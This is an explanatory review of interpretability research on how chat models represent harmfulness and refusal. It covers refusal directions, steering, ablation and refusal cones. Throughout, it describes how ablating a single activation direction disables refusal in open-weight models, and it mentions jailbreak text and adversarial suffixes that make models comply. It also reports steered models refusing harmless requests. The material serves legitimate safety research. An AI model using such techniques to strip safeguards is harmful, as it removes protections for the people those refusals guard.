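# Low-dimensional internal representations of harmfulness and refusal in language models

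## Directions in activation space and the two readings of a low-dimensional result

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are language models that developers train further to answer users and to refuse requests that could cause harm. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can read the numbers the model computes as it processes a request, and change them to see how the reply changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

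A language model's internal state has thousands of dimensions, but far fewer seem to govern refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) switched refusal off and on in 13 chat models by removing or adding one direction in that space. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request partly separately from the decision to refuse it. It is still unclear what such low-dimensional results mean. Models may sort many situations into a few abstract kinds and act on the kind. Or refusing may be a simple action that needs only a simple signal, whatever produces that signal.

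### From a request to activations

Suppose a user asks how to kill the lights in a room. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the list is 4,096 numbers long. It then passes through 32 layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reworks what has collected at the token. Both steps add their output to the list instead of replacing it:

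x(next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the token's residual stream, and its value at one layer is the token's activation at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a channel through which the model's components exchange information. The experiments are possible because every component only adds to the stream. An experimenter can therefore add to it or subtract from it too, and the later layers continue from the altered value. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each possible first token of the reply.

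That final token comes after the request, as part of the chat template, a fixed frame of markers that developers wrap around every request to show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The markers between the end of the request and the start of the reply are called post-instruction tokens, and for a given model they are the same every time. So if their activations differ from one request to the next, the difference must have come in through attention to the earlier text. The model produces the first word of the reply from the last of these tokens, which is why researchers studying refusal often examine activations there. The last token of the request itself is another natural place to look, because by then the model has processed the whole request but none of the closing markers.

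### Directions, steering and ablation

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r of length one. The projection of an activation x onto it, the single number r·x, measures how strongly the direction is present in x. Many researchers suspect that models store each concept as one direction, and call this the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list exceptions, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

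The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. The experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at one layer and one token, and subtracts:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector r. For example, in two dimensions, if the activations for harmful requests average (3, 1) and those for harmless requests average (1, 1), then d is (2, 0) and r is (1, 0). The second coordinate of d is zero because the two averages have the same second coordinate.

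Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + a r

With a = 2, an activation at the harmless mean moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the harmful requests lie on average. Directional ablation instead takes the component along r out of the activation:

x′ = x − r rᵀx

The activation (4, 2) has a projection of 4 onto r, so ablation subtracts 4 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 2). Arditi and colleagues add their direction at only one layer, but ablate it at every layer and every token so that no later component can restore it.

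In the example, ablation moves every activation to 0 on the first axis. The harmless mean is at 1 on that axis, so ablation changes harmless activations too and does not turn harmful ones into harmless ones. An experimenter therefore has to check that the model still behaves normally on ordinary requests, since a drop in refusals might only reflect damage to the model.

Difference-in-means finds whatever distinguishes the two lists of prompts, whether or not that is harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, all end in a full stop, while most of the harmless instructions in the Alpaca collection do not. A classifier that used only the punctuation would have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer stripped it from both. A direction is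 called a refusal direction if adding or ablating it raises or lowers the rate of refusal, and a harmfulness direction if it separates harmful from harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" in this functional sense, and allow that theirs could represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept that has a plain name.

### Probes, effective rank and sparse autoencoders

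A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a label. It computes p = σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is near 1 for, say, harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones, and w then serves as a direction. The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was the player's own or the opponent's reached 99% accuracy, while probes for whether it was black or white reached 62% to 75%. The lower result alone might have suggested that the model had no simple representation of the board. A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control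 task in which the experimenter assigns labels to words at random. A probe that does equally well on the random labels has learned nothing about the concept.

Some experiments produce many directions, such as one for each kind of harm, and then measure how many dimensions the whole set needs. The matrix with these vectors as its rows has singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, in decreasing order. Each singular value measures how much of the set lies along one of a series of perpendicular axes, the first of which captures the most. The squares of the singular values sum to the total squared length of the vectors.

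The effective rank is the smallest number of axes K that holds a chosen share τ of that total:

(s₁² + … + s_K²) / (s₁² + … + s_n²) ≥ τ

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure with τ at 95%. Two unit vectors 25 degrees apart have squared singular values of about 1.91 and 0.09, so one axis accounts for just over 95% of the total and the effective rank is 1. At 60 degrees the values are 1.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank is 2. Vectors can therefore differ noticeably in direction and still have an effective rank of 1. The way the vectors are computed can also lower the effective rank. If the same harmless average is subtracted to produce every vector, that shared term accounts for part of their similarity.

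A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training an SAE rewards a sum that closely matches the activation and penalises large coefficients z, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries features, and interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has dimensions, because models seem to represent extra concepts as nearly perpendicular directions. SAEs have no clear advantage for detecting a property that the experimenter can already label. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear methods. SAEs are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought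 to label.

### Readable, used, and the only thing used

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that a property can be read from a model's activations, that the model uses the property, and that the model uses nothing else. Evidence for one gives little support to the next.

A successful probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. Lee and colleagues call this representation formation and distinguish it from representation use, which requires that changing the representation produces the corresponding change in the output. They add that either claim is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, property and set of inputs.

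In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe reads differ from those the model uses. They took a probe for the truth of factual statements in Google's Gemma 2 9B and broke its weights down into SAE features. They also ranked the same features by how strongly the model's own True-or-False answer responded to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe favoured flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%, so the features only the probe favoured do affect the answer, but they explain rather little of what drives it.

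Activations can also affect a model's output when probes can decode little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in some activations from another image changed the model's count, although probes could decode little about the count from those activations.

Steering and ablation directly test whether a model uses a direction. If ablating a direction stops refusals, something later in the model depended on it. Llorente-Saguer's results show why a probe cannot replace this test. The small models in question had stopped refusing harmful requests after other people removed their refusal direction. A probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, to within 0.003 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

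The claim that a direction is all the model uses needs still more evidence, because an ablation can show that a direction matters without showing whether anything else does. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers refusals may not be unique and may not capture everything about how the model represents refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds that the usual difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 9B contains two separable parts, one tied to refusals of harmful requests and the other to refusals that the paper classes as self-reference. The two directions are 75 degrees apart, and ablating either one mainly reduces the kind of refusal it is tied to.

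Even the choice of token can change the direction. Llorente-Saguer extracted one harm direction from the tokens of the request and another from the last template token, at the same layer, and found them about 73 degrees apart. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless requests well when applied to the activations used to extract the other. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so 73 degrees suggests a partial overlap, though it is far from the result we would expect if every method recovered the same axis.

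### Compression or a simple output

Suppose an experiment finds one direction through which every refusal passes. Two quite different models could produce that result.

On the compression reading, the model maps many safety-relevant situations to a few abstract categories. It represents a request for a phishing email and a request for help harassing a colleague as two instances of harm, and its later layers respond to that category. On the output reading, the result is low-dimensional only because the output is a simple choice between refusing and complying. The model may still represent phishing and harassment separately, with a detector for each, and both detectors trigger refusal through the same direction. Ablating that direction stops refusals in either case, so ablation alone cannot distinguish the two readings.

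Considerable evidence supports the output reading. Refusals are so uniform that, for each family of models, Arditi and colleagues could estimate the chance of a refusal from the probability of one or two opening tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". A model needs only one direction to make a particular token more likely. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) attributes the low dimensionality to the training data. It finds that safety training on refusals with similar openings can produce a nearly one-dimensional representation of refusal, and that more varied openings can spread the representation over more dimensions. If so, we can learn something from the number of dimensions about how developers word refusals, but perhaps nothing about how models represent harm.

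How low-dimensional a result looks also depends on which token is measured. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of activations spreads over, in four open models. The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the template token where the model's reply is determined, and above 33 at tokens with ordinary content in each of the three models with a reported figure. Almost anything measured at that template token looks low-dimensional. Unrelated directions can also look related there, since the 95th percentile for chance pairs was a cosine of 0.41 to 0.51, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. A low dimension or a moderate overlap at that token is therefore weak evidence for a shared category.

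The compression reading is about the earlier stage, when the model is still processing the request, and none of this is evidence against compression there.

Which reading is right matters in practice because nobody can train a model on every dangerous situation it will meet. If models compress, training on a sample of situations could cover others that no one foresaw, because a new case would fall into an existing category and get the same response. If training only connects separate detectors to a common switch, a new kind of harm would have no detector, and what the model learned about other kinds would not help. But a coarse category also takes in cases that do not belong, so compression may be one source of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as the one about killing the lights.

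Both readings can be partly right. A model might group some harms together and keep others apart. It might also have a genuine category of harm that feeds a separate, very simple switch.

### Four observations that would favour compression

The output reading gives no reason to expect any of the following. Each could still have a simpler explanation, which an experiment has to rule out.

1. Different harms share a representation before the model forms its reply. The evidence has to come from the tokens of the request or, failing that, from what remains after the experimenter removes the refuse-or-comply signal. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) takes the second course. It strips out the low-dimensional part that goes with the decision and then measures how far pairs of harm categories still overlap. The overlap runs from about 0.04, close to chance, up to between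 0.7 and 0.8. The same pair of categories, deceptive or malicious requests and sexually explicit ones, overlaps strongly in Gemma 2 9B and little in Mistral 7B. Some harms, then, have more in common than a shared exit, but which ones they are varies with the model.

2. The shared representation drives several behaviours, not refusal alone. If a model really works with a category of harm, then steering along it should also alter, for instance, what the model answers when someone asks whether a request is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues built a task on this idea, in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for opposite replies. Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgement in OLMo 3, an open 7B model, by swapping larger and larger portions of its moral representation between matched requests. The wider the portion, the more the model's judgements followed the swap, whereas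 its refusals responded to a single harm direction and then levelled off. The two behaviours evidently drew on the same content to different extents. That is one model and 42 pairs of requests, however, and in Llama 3.1 8B refusal appeared to draw on moral content more broadly.

3. Kinds of case that the model never met in training fall on the same representation. "Unseen" can mean two things here. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on prompts from AdvBench and found that it also picked out the harmful prompts in two other collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Those prompts were new to the direction. They were probably not new in kind to the models, whose developers may well have trained them on similar requests. The stronger test needs a kind of harm that safety training left out, and outsiders can rarely establish that, since most developers do not publish their safety-training data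 in full.

4. Differences within the category do not change the behaviour. Two harmful requests may differ in topic and wording and still have the same projection onto the shared direction; if the model acts on the category, it should treat them alike. The model does not have to lose the detail. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions differ from one type of risk to another while refusal directions differ less, which is compatible with a model that keeps the distinctions and ignores them when it replies. But it is also what separate detectors on a common switch would look like. The way experimenters score the replies can create a false uniformity, too. Many studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Such a score gives the same mark to a curt refusal of a hacking request and to a refusal that points someone in distress towards a helpline,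 and would miss exactly the kind of difference that this test is about.

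## One direction that switches refusal on and off in thirteen chat models

Researchers could detect harmfulness in a model's activations before they could use those activations to switch refusal off. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted harmfulness directions from Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model. The directions correctly classified more than 90% of instructions that had not been used to find them as harmful or harmless. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the instructions came with jailbreak text, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, even though Vicuna then refused less.

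Steering had weaker effects in this early work. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post previewing their paper, Arditi and colleagues note that adding a harmfulness direction to Vicuna raised its refusals of harmless prompts by only 8 percentage points. They also describe 2023 experiments in which Nina Rimsky and colleagues built a refusal direction from multiple-choice answers. Steering with it changed which answer a model picked but did not stop the model from refusing open-ended requests.

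*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) studied safety prompts, the instructions that developers place before a conversation to make a model more careful. These prompts moved the activations of queries in a direction that made refusal more likely overall, but they did not clearly help models recognise harmful queries. This was an early sign that recognising harm and refusing might be separate, though nobody had yet shown that refusal depends on any one direction.

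### How Arditi and colleagues found the direction

Arditi and colleagues first looked for the attention heads and neurons that produce a refusal, but they found only a rough outline of a circuit and learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, described in the preview post, that many harmful requests produce a single intermediate feature, and that the model writes in a "should refuse" mode once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

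This is close to the compression reading, but the hypothesis does not specify whether the signal represents a category of harm or the decision to refuse.

The 13 models came from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute directions, and another 32 of each to choose among those directions. The harmful requests came from public collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers kept a harmful request only if the model refused it.

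They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and every post-instruction token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates. To compare them without generating full replies, the researchers took the total probability p of the model's typical refusal openings and converted it to log-odds:

refusal log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

A value of zero means that the model is as likely to open with a refusal as not. The best candidate was the one whose ablation gave the lowest log-odds on the harmful validation requests, subject to three conditions:

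- Adding the vector had to raise the log-odds on harmless requests above zero.
- Ablating it could change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests only slightly. Arditi and colleagues measured the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and required an average below 0.1.
- The vector had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

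The last condition matters for the output reading because a direction near the end of the network might only make an opening word less likely. Arditi and colleagues excluded the late layers, so they were looking for something the model computes before it selects its words.

### The effect on refusals

They tested the chosen direction on requests they hadn't used to find it: 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories of harm including malware, fraud and harassment, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. They scored the replies to harmful requests in two ways. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase. The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, judged safe.

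Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests across the 13 models, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. After ablation, at least 14 of the 100 replies contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe. Some of these may have been evasive or too vague to do harm, so the refusal score slightly overstates how completely the model's behaviour changed.

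Two other groups have repeated the basic test. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, steered three 7B chat models with a difference-in-means direction and scored the replies the same way. One of them, Llama 2 7B, was among the original 13.

| Model | Source | Refusal score, harmful requests | Safety score, harmful requests | Refusal score, harmless requests |
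|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Arditi and colleagues (ablation) | 0.95 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.15 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | Teo and colleagues (steering) | 0.97 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 1.00 |
| Qwen2 7B | Teo and colleagues (steering) | 0.99 → 0.11 | 0.99 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.91 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Teo and colleagues (steering) | 0.92 → 0.41 | 0.96 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.62 |

The result for Gemma is noticeably weaker than the others. The model still refused 41% of harmful requests and still answered 38% of harmless ones. We can't tell from these scores whether Gemma relies on something besides this direction or the direction was just a poor estimate of the best one.

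Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, tested whether this direction is special or whether any disturbance of the activations weakens safety training. In a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered refusals of harmful requests, but a control using a random direction of matched size did not. This was a small reproduction published on a personal site.

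### What the altered models could still do

An experimenter can also build the change into a model's weights. Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on models altered this way to check for damage. The altered models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, with small exceptions in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions are close to the kind that models refuse, since they include topics such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A model that has become less willing to refuse may also be less willing to reject a false premise. If so, the direction affects somewhat more than refusal in the narrow sense, which would be mild evidence for a broader category. However, removing safety training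 by other means also lowers TruthfulQA scores, so the drop is weak evidence about this direction in particular.

Llama 2 models with the direction removed began refusing many harmful requests again when given the long safety prompt that Meta wrote for them. An instruction to refuse can evidently cause refusals without the usual direction, perhaps because the model follows it like any other instruction. The direction therefore explains a model's default refusals better than it explains refusals in general.

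Steering also made models refuse harmless requests. In examples that Arditi and colleagues picked for their preview post, Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning, citing the field's potential for malicious use. When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that "Gamification is not appropriate for educational purposes" and warned that gamification can be addictive. The second reply does not open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so the direction must do more than make one opening word likely.

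Refusals in the training data usually come with reasons, so a model that has started to refuse will tend to give some. The complaint about gamification may therefore be just the usual wording of a refusal, though it is also possible that steering made the model represent these requests as harmful and that it refused for the reason it gave.

### What the method cannot distinguish

The paper's title refers to a single direction that mediates refusal. Because of how that direction was found, the experiment does not show that the model has a single representation of harm.

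Difference-in-means always returns exactly one vector, whatever the data look like. Suppose that a model stores requests about weapons at (1, 0), requests about fraud at (0, 1) and harmless requests at (0, 0). The two kinds of harm have nothing in common here, because each has its own axis. With equal numbers of each, the harmful requests average (0.5, 0.5), and the mean difference is

d = (0.5, 0.5) − (0, 0) = (0.5, 0.5)

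The corresponding unit vector r is about (0.71, 0.71). The projection onto r is 0.71 for both weapons and fraud and 0 for harmless requests, so r perfectly separates both harms from harmless requests. An experimenter who looked only at these projections would see a single "harmfulness" axis, even though the model has no such category.

Now suppose that the later layers contain a common switch that adds the two coordinates and triggers a refusal when the sum is near 1. Ablating r has the following effect:

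| Request | Activation | Sum | After ablation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Fraud | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The model stops refusing completely, but weapons and fraud are exactly as far apart as before. Adding d to a harmless request moves it to (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 1 and the model refuses. The toy model passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests for a bottleneck using two separate detectors and a shared switch, as in the output reading.

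The researchers' selection method adds to the problem because they ranked the candidate vectors by how well each controlled refusal. If a model represented harm in many separate ways in most of its layers and combined them in only one place, the search would pick out that place. The search would also pass over a direction that represented harm accurately but had little effect on refusal. The tests on new requests rule out the possibility that the chosen vector worked by luck on 32 validation prompts, but they cannot show that the rest of the model is organised in the same way.

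There is also a confound in the training prompts. Every harmful request in the set was one that the model refused, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions that chat models normally answer. The two lists therefore differ in harmfulness and in refusal at the same time. Suppose that each property has its own direction, u for harmfulness and v for the decision to refuse. A harmful, refused request sits at u + v and a harmless, answered one at 0, so the mean difference is

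d = u + v

Ablating d removes both parts and adding it supplies both, so refusals would stop and start in the same way whether the later layers respond to u, v or both. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which Zhao and colleagues used a year later. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions diverge in certain layers, especially the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

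One result in the paper suggests that v is the more important part. Arditi and colleagues also studied an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, the suffix reduced the projection of harmful requests onto the refusal direction to about the level of harmless ones, although the requests were as harmful as before. If the direction represented only harm and the model still detected the harm, the projection should have stayed high, as it apparently did for the harmfulness directions in Vicuna under similar text. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the methods of finding a direction were different, but it fits the name "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues chose.

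However, they chose that name for convenience and do not claim that the direction represents refusal. They also say they do not know how the model computes it from a request's text or turns it into the words of a refusal. They describe the paper as an existence proof and expect that better methods could find a cleaner direction. The result does not show that the direction is unique, and other researchers have since found several directions with much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) produces different styles of refusal by steering along four of them.

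### One vector need not have been enough

These objections limit what we can infer from the experiment, but it is still informative that the vector controls the model's behaviour. Difference-in-means always produces a vector, and the earlier attempts with multiple-choice answers show that a plausible direction can fail to stop open-ended refusals.

The toy example gives a sense of how surprising the success is. Take away the common switch, and let each kind of harm trigger refusals by itself whenever its own coordinate is high enough. With n kinds of harm on n perpendicular axes, each kind contributes 1/n to the mean difference. Ablating the resulting direction leaves a request with 1 − 1/n of the signal on its own axis. With two kinds that is half, which might be too little to trigger a refusal. With ten, the number of categories in JailbreakBench, it is 0.9:

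before ablation: (1, 0, 0, … , 0)
after ablation: (0.9, −0.1, −0.1, … , −0.1)

The change would barely affect a weapons detector. Adding the mean difference to a harmless request would have just as little effect, because it would add only 0.1 along each axis. If Llama 3 8B were built like this, ablating or adding one direction should have done very little, but ablation reduced its refusals from 95% to 1%.

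The experiment rules out the possibility that these models refuse through many independent pathways from request to reply. It is consistent with both the compression reading and the output reading, since one direction could control refusals either because representations of harm overlap or because refusals share a switch. Most of the later experiments on harmfulness and refusal can be seen as attempts to distinguish these two readings.

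Arditi and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence, which looks stronger than it is. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, to Gemma 7B's activations at the last token. In the middle and late layers, that axis alone separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and beyond a certain layer it coincided with the mean difference. Unlike difference-in-means, principal component analysis need not find an axis that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the toy example with weapons and fraud, where half of the requests are harmless, it would pick the axis that separates weapons from fraud, because the variance is 0.25 along that axis and only 0.125 along the one that separates harmful from harmless.

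In Gemma, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was larger than any single difference among the harmful requests. But these activations come from the last token, where the output reading also predicts a large gap between requests the model is about to refuse and those it is about to answer.

### Whether the pattern depends on model size

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which suggests that the result does not depend on a particular size. They were less sure it would hold for future models, which may be larger and trained differently. Teo and colleagues, who looked at how size affects linear structure in general, suspected that abstract concepts become directions only when activations have enough dimensions. Larger models usually have more.

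Their comparison uses emotion instead of safety because the smallest language models have no safety-trained versions. They gave models of different sizes short descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events, such as a message from a crush or a friend who fails to turn up, and plotted the activations on the two axes of greatest variance. At the third layer, activations for pleasant and unpleasant events were mixed in every model. At the last layer, they formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped heavily in smaller ones. Linear probes tested on emotions they weren't trained on were also clearly more accurate in models above roughly 2,000 dimensions.

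Teo and colleagues support this with a result from learning theory. The Rademacher complexity of a family of classifiers measures how well its best member can fit labels assigned by the toss of a coin. For linear classifiers on normally distributed data, it is at most about

L √(D / N)

where D is the number of dimensions, N the number of examples and L a limit on the size of the weights. With four times as many dimensions, the bound doubles. A linear classifier therefore has more freedom in a wide model, including the freedom to fit accidents of the sample. This cannot by itself explain why probes did better on emotions they had never seen, so the larger models probably do represent emotion more cleanly. But larger models also have more layers and more training behind them, and the comparison does not isolate the number of dimensions as the cause.

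It is also unclear how far the findings about emotion apply to refusal. One direction was enough to control refusal in Qwen 1.8B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, well below the width at which the emotion clusters separated. Refusal may become linear in smaller models than emotion does because developers train it directly, as a response with only a few common forms.

The group then tested whether refusal needs this structure. Near the start of each of their three chat models, they inserted a small bottleneck network, which compressed the activation to half as many dimensions and expanded it again. They then retrained the models on a mixture of refusals and ordinary replies. Steering had reduced the original Llama 2 7B's refusal score on harmful requests to 0.03. With the bottleneck, the score under steering was 0.95, compared with 0.55 for a copy retrained without it. Gemma reached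 0.82 with the bottleneck. The method helped Qwen2 little, with a score of 0.23 compared with 0.11 for the original model.

In the altered Llama model, harmful and harmless requests no longer formed separate clusters on the two main axes, although true and false statements still did, as did pleasant and unpleasant events. A plot of two axes could miss a safety direction along a third, but the model refused nearly all harmful requests without the prominent axis that the original had. If that holds up, ordinary training favours organising refusal along a single dominant direction, although a model can refuse reliably without one.

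## Cones of directions that all control refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction controls refusal in each of their 13 models, but did not determine whether other directions could too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*) found regions of activation space in which nearly every direction they tested can be used to turn refusal off and on.

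### Searching for a direction by its effects

Difference-in-means starts from activations, and the experimenter only checks afterwards what the resulting vector does. Wollschläger and colleagues reversed the order. They began with a random vector, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector in small steps until it had the effects they wanted. The search had three goals:

1. Ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.
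2. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests.
3. Ablating the direction leaves the model's replies to harmless requests unchanged, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The search fits each direction to a set of target replies. The researchers generated these replies with the model itself while ablating or adding its difference-in-means direction, so the search is not fully independent of the older method. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may hide mechanisms that produce other kinds of reply.

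In tests on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the new directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the difference-in-means direction raised the rate of harmful replies, as scored by a judge model, from 2.9% to 79.7%, and ablating the new direction raised it to 80.3%.

The side effects differed more. On TruthfulQA, where Arditi and colleagues saw a consistent drop, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without ablation. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered its score by 8.3 points to 52.8, while ablating the new direction lowered it by 4.4 points to 56.7. The new direction also caused a smaller loss in the other six models, though the difference was only 0.3 points in Qwen 2.5 3B.

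In Gemma 2 9B, almost half of the drop came from parts of the mean difference that aren't needed for refusal. The remaining 4.4 points could reflect a link between refusing requests and rejecting false premises, or imperfect optimisation.

### From one direction to a cone

If a search can find one such direction, it can also look for a region full of them. Wollschläger and colleagues define an N-dimensional concept cone by N basis vectors b₁ to b_N, each of length one and all perpendicular to each other. The cone consists of every combination

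r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

except the zero vector. With two basis vectors, this is a quarter of a plane. With three, it is the corner of a room, extended outwards without limit. The basis vectors have to be perpendicular because the search could otherwise return several near-copies of one direction. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative multiple of a refusal direction works against refusal, and would cancel the others.

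A region counts as a refusal cone only if every direction in it, including those between its edges, satisfies the three goals. The search therefore optimised the basis vectors together with random directions sampled from between them. The researchers then sampled 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time.

They report refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all three model families. In higher-dimensional cones, however, more of the sampled directions have little effect when ablated, even though others in the same cone still work well. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions deteriorate sharply at five dimensions. The limit of five is therefore a judgement about how much failure to tolerate, and the data contain no sharp boundary there.

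Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the cones of smaller models deteriorated faster. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for perpendicular directions, since an activation has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model. But 1,536 dimensions is already far more than a five-dimensional cone requires, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

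Adding directions worked more reliably than ablating them. Nearly all the directions sampled from the Qwen cones could make the model refuse harmless requests when added, including those from high-dimensional cones where ablation often failed.

The directions in a cone aren't interchangeable. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers took several directions from a four-dimensional cone and counted a request as answered if ablating any one of them produced an answer. This method got answers to more requests than ablating a single direction and generating the same number of varied replies, at least when that number was small. Different requests must therefore respond better to different directions.

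### How one decision can produce a cone

A model with a five-dimensional refusal cone does not necessarily have five reasons to refuse, as a small example shows.

Suppose that a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests sit at (1, 1), where the sum is 2, and harmless ones at (0, 0). Take any unit direction r = (a, b) in which neither number is negative. Ablating r from a harmful request leaves a sum of

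2 − (a + b)² = 1 − 2ab

because a² + b² = 1. This is never more than 1, so the model answers. Adding 2r to a harmless request gives a sum of 2(a + b), which is never less than 2, so the model refuses. Ablation does nothing to a harmless request at (0, 0), so the third goal holds too.

| Direction | Sum for a harmful request after ablation | Sum for a harmless request after adding twice the direction |
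|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 | 2.8 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 2.8 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 2 | 0 |

The first three directions control refusal, and the last has no effect. A whole quarter-plane of directions controls refusal, although refusal depends on comparing one number with a threshold.

We also can't tell from the cone what its coordinates mean. The first coordinate might represent that a request concerns a dangerous subject, and the second that the user intends harm. Or both might be copies of one general signal that rises for every kind of harm. The cone would be the same in either case, but only the general signal would be close to the compression reading.

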